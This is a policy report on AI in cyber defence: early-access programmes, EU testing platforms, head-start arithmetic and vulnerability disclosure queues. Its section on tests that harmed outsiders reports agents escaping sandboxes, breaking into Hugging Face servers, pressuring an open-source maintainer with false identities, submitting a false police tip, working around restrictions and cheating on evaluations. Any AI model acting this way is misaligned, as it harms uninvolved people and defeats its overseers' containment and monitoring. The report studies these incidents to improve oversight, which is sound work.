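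In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier called the low number of patches "weird" and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, since publishing them would help attackers. That reason does not apply to totals, such as how many reports each group of maintainers accepted, rejected or has yet to read.

All these counts leave out most of what the partners fixed in their own products. Mozilla's 271 additional fixes in one month exceed VulnCheck's total for seven months. A company with paid engineers, its own code and direct use of the model can evidently fix vulnerabilities much faster than a volunteer who receives a report from a stranger. Anthropic has since said that it will steadily shift its support from finding vulnerabilities to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the patches installed.

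### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and in April began expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) contrasts this approach with Anthropic's tighter control. OpenAI argued against limiting access to a small group of approved partners, and said the aim should be to equip trusted defenders faster than attackers can adapt.

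OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes giving users access in stages. Users first prove their identity through a largely automatic check, similar to the one a bank makes before opening an account. They then get existing models that refuse fewer requests about security work. Users who give further proof that they are professional defenders can ask for a higher tier. In April the highest tiers offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI first gave it only to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers.

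Users in the higher tiers may have to give up some privacy. OpenAI may limit *zero data retention*, under which it keeps no record of what a customer asks. It may also limit access through other companies' platforms, where it sees less of who is using the model and why. An identity check only establishes who opened an account. If that person turns to crime or loses the password, OpenAI can find out only by watching what the account does.

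The programme is now called Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gives verified defenders OpenAI's main models for common defensive work, and Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive tasks. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using the programme by September. On 5 November OpenAI added GPT‑6 Cyber, which it trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the limits a researcher sets.

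OpenAI also runs Patch the Planet with the security firm Trail of Bits. Experts check what the models find, then write and test a patch before the maintainer has to do anything. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page lists 1,885 findings in 65 open-source projects and 661 patches, of which maintainers had accepted 458 (24% of the findings and 69% of the patches).

OpenAI's 24% is twice Anthropic's share, but OpenAI worked on far fewer projects and may have chosen maintainers who wanted the help. Accepted patches also may not have reached users. Still, maintainers accepted more than two-thirds of the patches they were offered, which suggests that early access does more good when the finder also supplies a tested patch.

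### American trusted partners and the European Blueprint

The United States has no public rule for who qualifies as a trusted partner under Executive Order 14409. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration approved GPT-5.6's first customers one by one in June. A water utility that wanted the model had no list of requirements to meet and could not tell whether officials had rejected it or never considered it.

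The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria for early access based on an organisation's function. A company that runs a regional power grid could qualify for that reason, whatever its relations with the White House or the developer. Officials would still have to judge whether the company could keep the model secure, but a rejected applicant could point to the criterion it met, and a journalist could check whether similar companies got the same decision.

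The European Commission plans to publish criteria of this kind in a *European Blueprint for structured access*, which it is drafting with ENISA. The Record called the Blueprint the most significant measure in the July Action Plan. Under the European Commission's outline, it will contain:

- criteria for different kinds of applicant, including EU institutions, national authorities, critical infrastructure operators, security companies and researchers, and a way of identifying them
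- security conditions, so that access does not create undue risk
- a mechanism to speed up access for those who qualify, through which developers would also tell the EU early about planned programmes and users could share what they learn
- contingency measures for cases where a developer or a foreign government restricts or withdraws access

The Commission promised the Blueprint for the last quarter of 2026, but it did not appear to have been published by early December. Nobody can yet judge whether its criteria are precise enough to decide a real application.

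The Blueprint will be guidance and will place no new duties on developers. An American company could agree that a Spanish hospital network meets the criteria and still refuse it access. The Commission has some indirect influence, because the Code of Practice mentions staged access as one way to reduce systemic risk, and a developer that follows the Blueprint could cite this as a safety measure. The Commission will also explore joint procurement, in which member states buy access together. A single contract for many governments would be harder to turn down than separate requests from each.

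ENISA's attempt to get Mythos shows why the Commission wants contingency measures. Bloomberg reported on 2 June that the agency was about to receive access. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that the EU first had to set up a mechanism with suitable safeguards, and that an ENISA official confirmed the agency did not yet have active access. The American export controls came ten days after the Bloomberg report. On 7 July, a week after Commerce lifted them, Euronews (2026) reported that ENISA and other European authorities had gained restricted access through Project Glasswing, after intense lobbying by Brussels.

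Europe was responsible for part of that delay. If agencies know the security conditions in advance, they can prepare before a developer makes an offer. But European guidance could not have prevented the American controls, so a useful contingency plan would have to name a substitute model and provide for staff to practise with it beforehand.

The AI Office can demand access to a model to check whether its developer obeys the AI Act, but this power does not give a hospital or an electricity company the right to use the model on its own network.

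### The head-start argument

The case for structured access rests on three premises:

1. Defenders get the new capability before attackers do.
2. Defenders can fix enough flaws while they have the lead.
3. Attackers catch up later, so the lead is real but temporary.

If all three are true, attackers will find fewer unfixed flaws when they get the capability than they would have found on the day the model was ready. Anthropic made a similar argument when it launched Project Glasswing, warning that it would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate".

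A made-up example shows how the premises interact. Suppose a new model can find 10,000 serious flaws. Defenders need two months to organise and then fix 1,000 a month. After eight months, an equally capable open-weight model appears. Defenders have then had six months of repair, so they have fixed 6,000 flaws and 4,000 remain. In general,

R = F − r × (L − d)

where *R* is the number of flaws remaining, *F* the number at the start, *r* the number fixed each month, *L* the lag in months before attackers catch up, and *d* the delay before repairs begin. (The formula applies as long as *L* is at least *d* and flaws remain.) Defenders would need a lag of 12 months to fix everything. Starting repairs at once would leave 2,000 flaws, and doubling the rate of repair would leave none.

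The number of flaws remaining understates the benefit of a head start. If the developer had released the model to everyone at once and repairs had gone at the same speed, 4,000 flaws would also remain after eight months, but attackers could have searched for every unfixed flaw in the meantime. A better measure is the *flaw-month*, one unfixed flaw within attackers' reach for one month.

| Attackers catch up after | Flaws remaining then | Flaw-months of exposure until all are fixed |
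|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 10,000 | 70,000 |
| 4 months | 8,000 | 32,000 |
| 7 months | 5,000 | 12,500 |
| 8 months | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| 12 months | 0 | 0 |

An eight-month lead thus prevents 89% of the exposure, although 40% of the flaws remain when it ends. The example treats all flaws as equally dangerous. If defenders can tell which flaws attackers would use and fix those first, even a short lead is worth more than the table suggests.

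### How quickly attackers catch up

Open-weight models limit any policy of controlled access, so the best available value for *L* is AISI's estimate that they trail the best closed models by 4 to 7 months. In the example, a lag of that length leaves 5,000 to 8,000 flaws.

People who disagree about access controls mostly agree on how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in cyber capabilities. Greg Brockman writes in *The Defender's Window* that the lag is only a few months. He is president of OpenAI, which gains when customers feel they must act quickly, but the security researcher Joshua Saxe gives the same figure while arguing against restrictions. In *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, the think tank CSIS expects attackers to have models in the near term that can find unknown vulnerabilities.

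An open model that matches a closed one on AISI's ranges may still be worse at some kinds of attack, and running it at scale takes expensive hardware. But attackers can train an open model further for their own purposes. The lag also starts when the closed model is finished, so a developer that spends two months negotiating over trusted partners has used up two months of it.

The EU is testing Chinese open-weight models to assess what they can and cannot do, according to *EU eyes AI defense as it tests China's open-weight models* (Chang, October 2026). No results are public. The tests could show officials what attackers can already do with open models, and whether one could replace an American model if Europe loses access to it.

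### How much defenders can fix in time

The example assumed 1,000 repairs a month, but Anthropic's 629 confirmed open-source patches in just under eight months come to about 80 a month. At that pace, six months of work would remove 480 of the 10,000 flaws. An eight-month lead would prevent only about 12% of the exposure, because most of the flaws would stay open for years after attackers caught up.

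This estimate is too pessimistic for software as a whole. These counts exclude fixes that large companies make to their own code, and the maintainers of the Linux kernel alone patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. The example's rate is plausible for well-staffed projects but far too high for many volunteer ones. Early access therefore helps most where engineers are ready to make repairs, and a policy that grants it without adding people to do that work wastes much of the head start.

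### Whether defenders really get there first

For some flaws, the selected defenders had no lead. Anthropic found that weaker public models could identify the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report that preceded the export controls. Schneier goes further and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding software vulnerabilities. In AISI's tests, however, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a long simulated attack. The partners' advantage in April was therefore probably larger in exploiting and combining flaws than in finding them.

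Attackers might also get hold of the restricted model, and the risk grows with the number of users. Suppose, for illustration, that each partner independently has a 0.1% chance of having an account stolen in a given month. The chance of at least one theft that month is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%, with 50 partners, and about 86% with 2,000. The comparison shows why a programme as broad as Daybreak depends on monitoring, while one with 50 partners can rely more on choosing them well.

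A stolen account does limited damage if the developer notices and closes it. If someone stole the model's weights, defenders would permanently lose their head start, because the developer could not take the weights back. There is no public evidence that anyone has stolen the weights of Mythos or of OpenAI's cyber models. The NCSC reported in November that attackers use illegally resold access to commercial models, but it did not say that this included models reserved for defenders. Distillation is a slower way to copy a model's abilities. OpenAI disrupted a coordinated distillation campaign, according to a headline dated 30 September on its *Security* page.

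### The case for wider release

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) rejects the head-start policy as a whole. Saxe argues that defenders gain more than attackers from a tool that everybody has, because they outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and control the software under attack. Saxe also argues that skilled attackers could already break into almost any organisation without AI, and that attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models, where the developer's staff can watch and block them, when open ones are nearly as good. Saxe would therefore make strong closed models widely available, with monitoring and a quick response to abuse.

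The example can test part of this. Suppose general release brings in enough defenders to double the repair rate to 2,000 flaws a month, after the same two-month delay, but gives attackers the model immediately. The exposure is then 45,000 flaw-months. A restricted release with the slower repair rate leaves less exposure if the lag is longer than about two and a half months, as it is on AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months.

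The result could reverse if either of two assumptions is wrong. If monitoring keeps attackers off closed models, general release doesn't give them the model immediately and may well be the better choice. But the resold accounts that the NCSC describes suggest that monitoring stops only some attackers. If wider access more than doubled the speed of repair, the benefit could outweigh the earlier exposure. That seems unlikely at present for open-source software, whose maintainers already have more reports than they can handle.

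Saxe wrote in July that the crisis supporters of restriction predicted had not arrived. The surge in attacks that autumn weakens this point less than one might expect, because the attackers mostly used known weaknesses and freely available tools. A short period of restricted access looks justified for a model that is clearly ahead of every public model, but less so each month as open models approach it.

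### Small operators and countries left out

Early access went first to some of the world's richest companies. Small organisations still benefit, because a rural clinic runs the same browser and operating system as a large bank and gets the same patches. But those patches don't fix weaknesses in an organisation's own set-up, such as a forgotten account or an exposed control panel. Attackers in late 2026 mostly looked for weaknesses of this kind, and nobody at Apple or Google will find them.

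A small operator seldom needs the most capable model for this work. Brockman asked the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol to check a simple personal website, and it found 13 issues in about 15 minutes, then fixed them over the next hour. Many were probably harmless on their own. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter that more than 150 organisations supported in August, likewise recommends cheaper models for broad coverage and frontier models for the hardest problems. A water utility with two technicians mainly lacks the time to act on the findings and someone who can tell whether a change would interrupt the supply.

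OpenAI has committed $1 billion to this group, mostly as subsidised access, along with training and technical help. It wants recipients to use the credits within six months and gives priority to water and electricity operators, local governments, community banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers. After attacks on American water systems, it offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, plus access and technical assistance. It is also running a pilot that pairs the models with guided training, in partnership with MS-ISAC, an organisation through which American state and local bodies share threat information.

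OpenAI's April plan also relies on security companies to reach smaller infrastructure providers, TechInformed reports. One security company can serve hundreds of towns that couldn't run such a model themselves. But the company also becomes responsible for much of the oversight, and an attacker who broke into it might reach both the model and hundreds of customers' networks.

Countries outside the programmes have fewer options. Glasswing's expansion reached more than 15 countries, which leaves out most of the world. OpenAI's billion-dollar offer starts with the United States, though the company said it would extend it to partner countries. A government elsewhere still gets the patches for Windows and Linux, but nobody with early access is likely to examine its national tax software. The government can wait for general release or use open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese.

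Saxe considers dependence on Chinese models more dangerous than the extra capability attackers would gain from American open-weight models, because Chinese models may end up running commands on important servers. That comparison is hard to test, since nobody has shown that a leading Chinese model contains hidden malicious behaviour. Still, restricting American models raises this concern, which is missing from the head-start argument. Admitting more countries to the early-access programmes would reduce it, but would also create more accounts to protect.

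### OpenAI's proposals of October 2026

On 21 October OpenAI published *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals based on a "defender's window", a brief period when AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last. OpenAI asks governments to give defenders advanced AI before offensive capabilities become widely available. It also wants governments to require model developers, model hosts, businesses that build on the models and users to secure the systems they control. The August open letter had already asked governments to speed up trusted access programmes, especially for suppliers to critical infrastructure, and to fund defence for essential services that lack staff or money.

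OpenAI has a commercial interest in almost all of this. If governments pay for defensive AI in hospitals and waterworks, OpenAI will be one of the few companies able to supply it. Organisations that build their security around free credits may find it hard to switch suppliers when the credits run out. Duties on hosting companies would also apply to those that serve open-weight models, which compete with OpenAI's own.

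The proposals would bind OpenAI too, and the company cites its own failure in the Hugging Face incident as a reason for them. The central factual claim, that the advantage is temporary, is also consistent with AISI's independent estimate of the lag. The case is weaker on whether access improves security. Governments deciding whether to fund more such access would learn more from the number of flaws recipients had fixed six months later than from the billion dollars of credits OpenAI gives away.

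## Safe environments for testing AI on cyber tasks

A hospital with early access to a capable model still has to decide whether to let the model work on its network. The model might find forgotten accounts, but it might also mistake the night shift's logins for an attack and lock doctors out of patient records. The hospital can only safely learn how the model would behave by testing it outside that network first.

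The European Commission's Action Plan distinguishes this kind of test from a pre-deployment evaluation. An evaluation under the AI Act assesses the risks a model poses and how well its developer has reduced them, while a test for cyber resilience assesses whether a model suits a particular security task. The Commission notes that the two need different skills and resources.

Tests of a model's danger and tests of its value to defenders also need different set-ups. Someone measuring danger turns the safeguards off, allows a large token budget and measures the model's best performance. A defender tests the version it would really use, on a budget it can afford, and looks at ordinary and worst performance. A success rate of one in ten would worry an evaluator if the task were breaking into a network, but it would be too low to be useful to a hospital that needs to detect intrusions.

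Safeguards can make a model unsuitable for defence. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's security team tried to use frontier models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The Record reports that the models' safety filters blocked the work because the data contained attack commands. The team instead ran an open-weight model on its own computers. A rehearsal could have revealed the problem in time for the team to arrange access to a less restricted model.

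### The planned EU testing platform

ENISA and the JRC are to organise a secure platform for such rehearsals. They will work with member states and with EU bodies including Europol and CERT-EU, which protects the EU institutions' networks. The European Commission (2026) intends the platform to help operators in critical sectors such as finance, energy, health, transport and public administration. The JRC already manages a platform it could upgrade for this purpose.

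Under the Action Plan, a test by an electricity company would go roughly as follows:

1. The company gets access from ENISA, which controls entry in coordination with the JRC, and accepts shared rules on security and confidentiality.
2. It brings its own tools and its own *access key*, the code that identifies a customer to an AI developer's service. It also pays its own costs.
3. It chooses how to run the test and takes responsibility for the method. For example, it might ask the model to detect and contain an intrusion in a simulated control room.
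4. ENISA combines the outcomes from many participants. It will also publish guidance on using AI models securely, for organisations that never took part.

A simulated control room for a power grid is one example of a cyber range. Engineers copy a power company's control software and network layout onto computers with no connection to the grid. If the AI model being tested disconnects the wrong substation, nobody loses power, and the engineers can restore the copy and try again. They can also stage a full attack, which would be unsafe on a working grid.

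The Commission wants to adapt and expand existing cyber ranges, and to build new ones only for sectors that have none. Companies can pledge their own ranges and may receive aggregated test information in return. Using existing ranges should save time, but a range that closely copies a real power network would also help an attacker understand that network, so its owner will want strict limits on who sees it.

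Letting participants bring their own keys keeps the platform cheap, but means it does not provide access to any models. Companies outside Anthropic's and OpenAI's early-access programmes can test only generally available and open-weight models. Testing the most restricted models on the platform will therefore depend on how well the Commission's Blueprint for structured access works.

The costs may also keep out small operators. Suppose a water utility wants to compare three models on 20 simulated incidents, running each model ten times on each incident. At $20 a run, the 600 runs would cost $12,000, not including staff time to review the results. That expense would be minor for a national grid operator but might deter a utility with two technicians.

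ENISA may find the outcomes hard to combine because participants choose their own methods, including token limits. It could still let them choose, but require them all to report the model version, the token limit and the number of runs.

A test that uses an access key also cannot be completely offline, because a commercial model runs on its developer's computers. The scaffold can pass text between the range and those computers while the range itself has no route to the internet. The platform's operators would then have only one connection to monitor, but they would still need rules on what participants may reveal through it about their networks.

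The Commission promised the platform for the last quarter of 2026. It is unclear whether it had opened by early December.

### Regulatory sandboxes and counterparts abroad

Article 57 of the AI Act also provides for *regulatory sandboxes*. These are legal arrangements, unlike the isolated software environments that programmers call sandboxes. A company develops or tests a new AI system for a limited time, under a plan agreed with a national authority that supervises and advises it. If the company follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it does not face administrative fines for breaking the Act, but it remains liable for harm to other people.

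| | EU evaluation capacity | EU testing platform | Regulatory sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Is this model dangerous, and do its safeguards work? | Does this model do a security task well? | How can this new system comply with the law? |
| Main users | Model developers and the AI Office | Critical infrastructure operators and public authorities | Companies developing AI systems |
| Who runs it | A body chosen through an open call | ENISA and the JRC | National authorities |
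| Use under the AI Act | Evidence about systemic risk | Not meant for compliance | A final report that can support compliance |

A company building an AI intrusion detector for power stations might use both a regulatory sandbox and a cyber range, since neither would replace the other. It could use the sandbox to settle which legal duties apply to the detector, and the range to test whether the detector shuts down the wrong machine.

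The United Kingdom has strong cyber ranges, but AISI uses them mainly to measure how dangerous AI models are. In the United States, section 3 of Executive Order 14409 does not provide for a shared range, so trusted partners have to arrange their own tests.

Australia has published guidance instead of building a platform. *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), issued on 12 November by the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, covers both capability assessments and trials of AI for defence. It treats them together because either may give an agent credentials, tools and access to a network. It advises organisations to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse these, to issue short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly, and to practise emergency shutdowns. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Any organisation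 can follow this advice without applying for a place, but each must build and pay for its own environment.

### Tests that harmed outsiders

A cyber range gives an agent a simulated target, but it protects real systems only if the agent cannot reach them. In the summer of 2026, several leading testers found that their agents had reached real systems.

The most serious known case began as an internal evaluation at OpenAI, which had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. The agents got past the controls meant to isolate them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained limited private data and gained credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. OpenAI (2026) found that the agents had also used four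 accounts on four other online services. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, and OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

OpenAI noticed the break-in late. Its agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, and its staff connected it to the intrusion the next day.

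There had been earlier signs in late May, when an OpenAI team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July the company opened a security incident over damage to an internal service, fixed some of the weaknesses and restarted its cyber evaluations. The people leading that response did not understand the significance of what the other team had seen in May. A separate escape also came to light that month. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused a different pre-release model after it left its sandbox and posted to GitHub.

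OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to the design of the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have had no solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents were trying to find the answers elsewhere, but this did not improve their scores.

AISI had its own incident in the same month, described in its *Incident Report*. The institute ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges. In ten of these runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

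AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, as a human attacker would have, so they had not escaped. It had also switched off the developers' cyber filters. Nine of the ten runs involved Claude Mythos 5, which AISI tested in 43 runs, and one involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which it tested in 35. The difference is suggestive, but the runs were not independent, because some agents found and reused what earlier ones had left online.

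The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert on 28 July. The alert came from the institute's general network security because nobody had set up monitoring for the evaluation itself.

Anthropic disclosed further cases on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. Police had marked the tip as spam but, according to Fortune, called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

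These disclosures show that the problem is wider than one careless company, but they can't be used to calculate how often tests go wrong, because organisations with poor monitoring would have less to disclose. In July AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Most cheating stays inside the test, but an agent that looks for the answer instead of solving the problem has a reason to look outside it.

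### What the testers changed

Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This addresses the cases that arose in testing, but not the disclosed actions that occurred while staff were using Claude for other work.

OpenAI made its changes in stages. By late August, it had moved the models' work to more isolated environments and required automatic monitoring of written reasoning in evaluations where models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol have tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold while it tested the safeguards on smaller runs.

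These measures did not prevent another failure, in which a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company reported that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the barriers. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

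The halt system is useful, but in July OpenAI took much longer to notice the problem than to stop the agents. Noticing took eight days from the first code on Hugging Face's servers. Under the new rules, deciding what to do and stopping the agents should together take about 31 minutes at most for a severe alert. Without an earlier alert, a faster halt in July would have made almost no difference to the total delay.

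OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but the company had used the same incident to improve its monitoring. A monitor may detect a known failure much more easily than a new one, so the estimate would be more reliable if it were based on incidents the monitor's designers had never seen.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It resumed most testing around the start of October, after restricting internet access, introducing monitoring during runs and changing how it designs evaluations, with support from the NCSC. It also decided to check more carefully that agents can solve each task by the intended route. In some of the July runs, a mistake in the instructions had made the intended route appear impossible.

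AISI's statement of 12 October, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), argues that progress has outpaced several methods for managing risk, and that risks now arise earlier, while companies are still developing a model. It followed the prime minister's promise in September to work towards standards for the secure development of the most capable systems. AISI wants to develop best practices for developers with industry and with partners such as CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

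The statement imposes no requirements on developers, and AISI says it is not meant to. The practices in it could later inform formal technical standards. Starting with a voluntary approach has some merit, since nobody yet knows which controls work best and a law written in October 2026 might have locked in the wrong ones. But a company that ignores good practice can harm people who never agreed to take part in its tests.

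### Who should oversee tests inside companies

Much of the policy on frontier models concerns their release. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a government that reviewed every model before launch might never have seen it.

An industry plan has the same weakness. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body to test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea and compared it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that supervises American stockbrokers. Such a body could also set rules for internal tests, but it would need the right to inspect those tests long before a company had anything to deploy.

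Companies could start with their own auditors. The main difficulty, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), is that auditors who can see evaluations, logs and code give better assurance, but every additional person with access is a security risk. Using the company's own staff reduces that risk but makes the audit less independent. At OpenAI, an auditor with access to both teams' records might have connected the signs from May with the incident of 5 July, though an employee might have hesitated to delay the company's most important research.

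*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal in the United States, calls for independent examiners inside AI companies, an arrangement modelled on federal oversight of large banks and nuclear power plants. It argues that outside researchers usually arrive only after something has gone wrong. This happened at OpenAI, where METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the models' behaviour after the break-in.

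*Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists weak controls on internal deployment, training and containment among ten gaps in Britain's rules. The committee points out that AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents. If Parliament created a regulator, AISI would be an obvious candidate for the role. But AISI's own agents acted against real people, so it would also need an outside inspector. It has sensibly asked METR to review the July incident, but this leaves the institute to agree the scope of its own review.

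Resident examiners seem the best of these options for the few companies whose models can break into real systems. Their most valuable power would be a say in whether tests restart after an incident. A team under pressure to finish an evaluation will tend to treat fixing a fault as enough reason to continue. OpenAI restarted its tests in July before it understood what had happened. It has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve its restart, but those people still work for OpenAI.

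### Realism and containment

Evaluators chose the settings that proved dangerous because stricter ones can hide part of a model's ability. AISI judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not reconsider that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

The risk depends heavily on how the model is set up. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during a hacking evaluation. Running the model with the instructions and scaffold of the public ChatGPT service could reduce the rate of compromise more than a hundredfold. A hospital testing a commercial model with its normal safeguards in place therefore probably faces much less risk than an evaluator who has removed them, though it should still keep the model away from live equipment.

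Reliable measurement requires many runs, which raises the risk that at least one will produce an action against outsiders. A barrier that seems good enough for one demonstration may therefore be far too weak for a proper evaluation. If each run has a 1% chance of producing such an action, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one in 122 runs is 1 − 0.99¹²², or about 71%. Even at 0.1% per run, it is about 11%.

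Evaluators can often replace the live internet with stored copies of the software and documents that an agent needs. But the agent then loses access to recent information and cannot use outside services as an attacker might. It may also recognise the set-up as artificial. In April AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name and identified one of its operators. Evaluators should therefore not count on fooling a capable model.

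These losses matter mainly when a model fails, because the missing connection might be the reason. Evaluators could therefore start with a closed range and add access to particular sites only when a failure would affect a decision, with staff watching the run live. Models solved Zero Energy in a simulated network, and AISI published that result two months after tightening its controls.

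## Handling vulnerabilities at the rate AI finds them

A model that does well in a cyber range can go on to find flaws in real software. Somebody then has to check each flaw, fix it and tell users. The system for doing this dates from when finding flaws was slow and expensive.

### Names, scores and lists

Most publicly known flaws have a *CVE identifier* (short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), such as CVE-2026-111497. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, runs the CVE programme with money from CISA, and hundreds of companies and other bodies assign the identifiers. A shared identifier lets a hospital, its software supplier and a government agency confirm that they are discussing the same flaw.

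Many entries also have a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), where 9 or more counts as critical. The score reflects how easy a flaw is to exploit and how much damage could follow, but not whether anyone is exploiting it. Attackers never use most high-scoring flaws, so CISA keeps a separate list, the *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* (KEV) catalogue, of flaws that attackers have already used.

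The number of entries published by the CVE programme was rising before the latest models appeared, from about 40,000 in 2024 to about 48,000 in 2025. In early November 2026, *CISA to federal agencies* (Zorz, 2026) reported on an exploited flaw numbered CVE-2026-118527. That number suggests a large increase, although it is not a count of entries, because the programme hands out numbers in blocks and some go unused.

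American Banker's *A cyberdefense 'pillar' for banks faces 'existential crisis'* reports that AI tools are flooding the CVE database with new flaws and sharply lowering the quality of its data. NIST's National Vulnerability Database used to supplement thin entries with scores and lists of affected products. NIST now does this for a much narrower set of flaws, according to a post on home.social's *#cisa* page. For other flaws, a small organisation that relied on these free additions must now buy the analysis, do it itself or go without.

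### Disclosure deadlines

Under coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw usually gives the developer a deadline, then publishes the details whether or not a fix is ready. Publishing at once would tell attackers about the flaw before a fix exists. Without a deadline, the developer would have little reason to hurry, and someone else might find the flaw in the meantime.

No general law in the United States or the EU sets how long developers have to fix a flaw before its finder publishes the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-days, gives developers 90 days. If they release a fix in that time, the team waits 30 days after the release before publishing, so that users can install the update. When attackers are already using a flaw, developers get seven days. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University normally publishes after 45 days.

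The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) helps when someone who finds a flaw cannot reach the developer, or when one flaw affects many companies' products. People can send it reports without opening an account through *VINCE*, its online platform, which CISA sponsors. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), published in July with the NSA and British, Dutch and Japanese agencies, is a guide for organisations that want to receive reports directly.

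### Why finding flaws faster does not help by itself

Suppose, for illustration, that the developers of a large product receive 300 valid reports a week and can fix 200. The backlog grows by 100 a week and reaches 2,600 after 26 weeks. The developers need 13 weeks to clear that many, so a new report waits 13 weeks for its turn. In general,

B = (a − c) × t  and  W = B / c

where *a* is the number of reports arriving each week, *c* the number the developers can fix, *t* the number of weeks, *B* the backlog and *W* the wait in weeks for a new report. (The formulas assume no backlog at the start and at least as many arrivals as fixes.)

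| Situation | Backlog after 26 weeks | Wait for a new report |
|---|---|---|
| 300 reports and 200 fixes a week | 2,600 | 13 weeks |
| AI raises reports to 400 a week | 5,200 | 26 weeks |
| Removing duplicates cuts reports to 240 a week | 1,040 | 5.2 weeks |
| More staff or better tools raise fixes to 250 a week | 1,300 | 5.2 weeks |
| Fixes rise to 300 a week | 0 | none |

With 400 reports a week, the developers still fix only 200, so faster discovery lengthens the queue without making the product safer. The extra reports have some value if the developers can tell which flaws are most dangerous, because they can then fix the worst 200 from a larger pool.

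Sorting changes which reports wait, but it does not shorten the queue. If 30 of the 300 weekly reports are urgent and go to the front, 170 fixes a week remain for the other 270. The backlog is still 2,600, and an ordinary report now waits about 15 weeks. This is worthwhile if the developers sort correctly, but a flaw they wrongly rate as ordinary stays open longer than it would in a simple queue.

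The queue also causes developers to miss disclosure deadlines. In the original example, a report that arrives in week *t* waits *t*/2 weeks, so new reports start to miss a 45-day deadline after about 13 weeks and a 90-day deadline after about 26 weeks. Finders would then publish flaws that the developers had not yet had time to work on.

Real queues are less regular, since one flaw may take ten minutes to fix and another a month. Developers can also reduce the number of reports by preventing some flaws in the first place. The European Commission recommends *memory-safe* software development, which largely prevents mistakes like the one with the overlong image caption. Rewriting old code this way is slow, but it removes a whole class of flaws at once.

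### Time to exploit and time to patch

Attackers can now use AI to write exploits for newly discovered flaws within minutes, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). It also cites the security company Mandiant, which said in March that patches lagged behind exploits by an average of seven days.

That average combines zero-days with flaws that attackers exploit after a patch exists. If attackers first used half of all exploited flaws 30 days before the patch and the other half 16 days after it, the average would also be seven days before the patch. Installing updates faster would protect users from many attacks on the second group of flaws, but from none of the attacks on the first group that happened before the patch existed.

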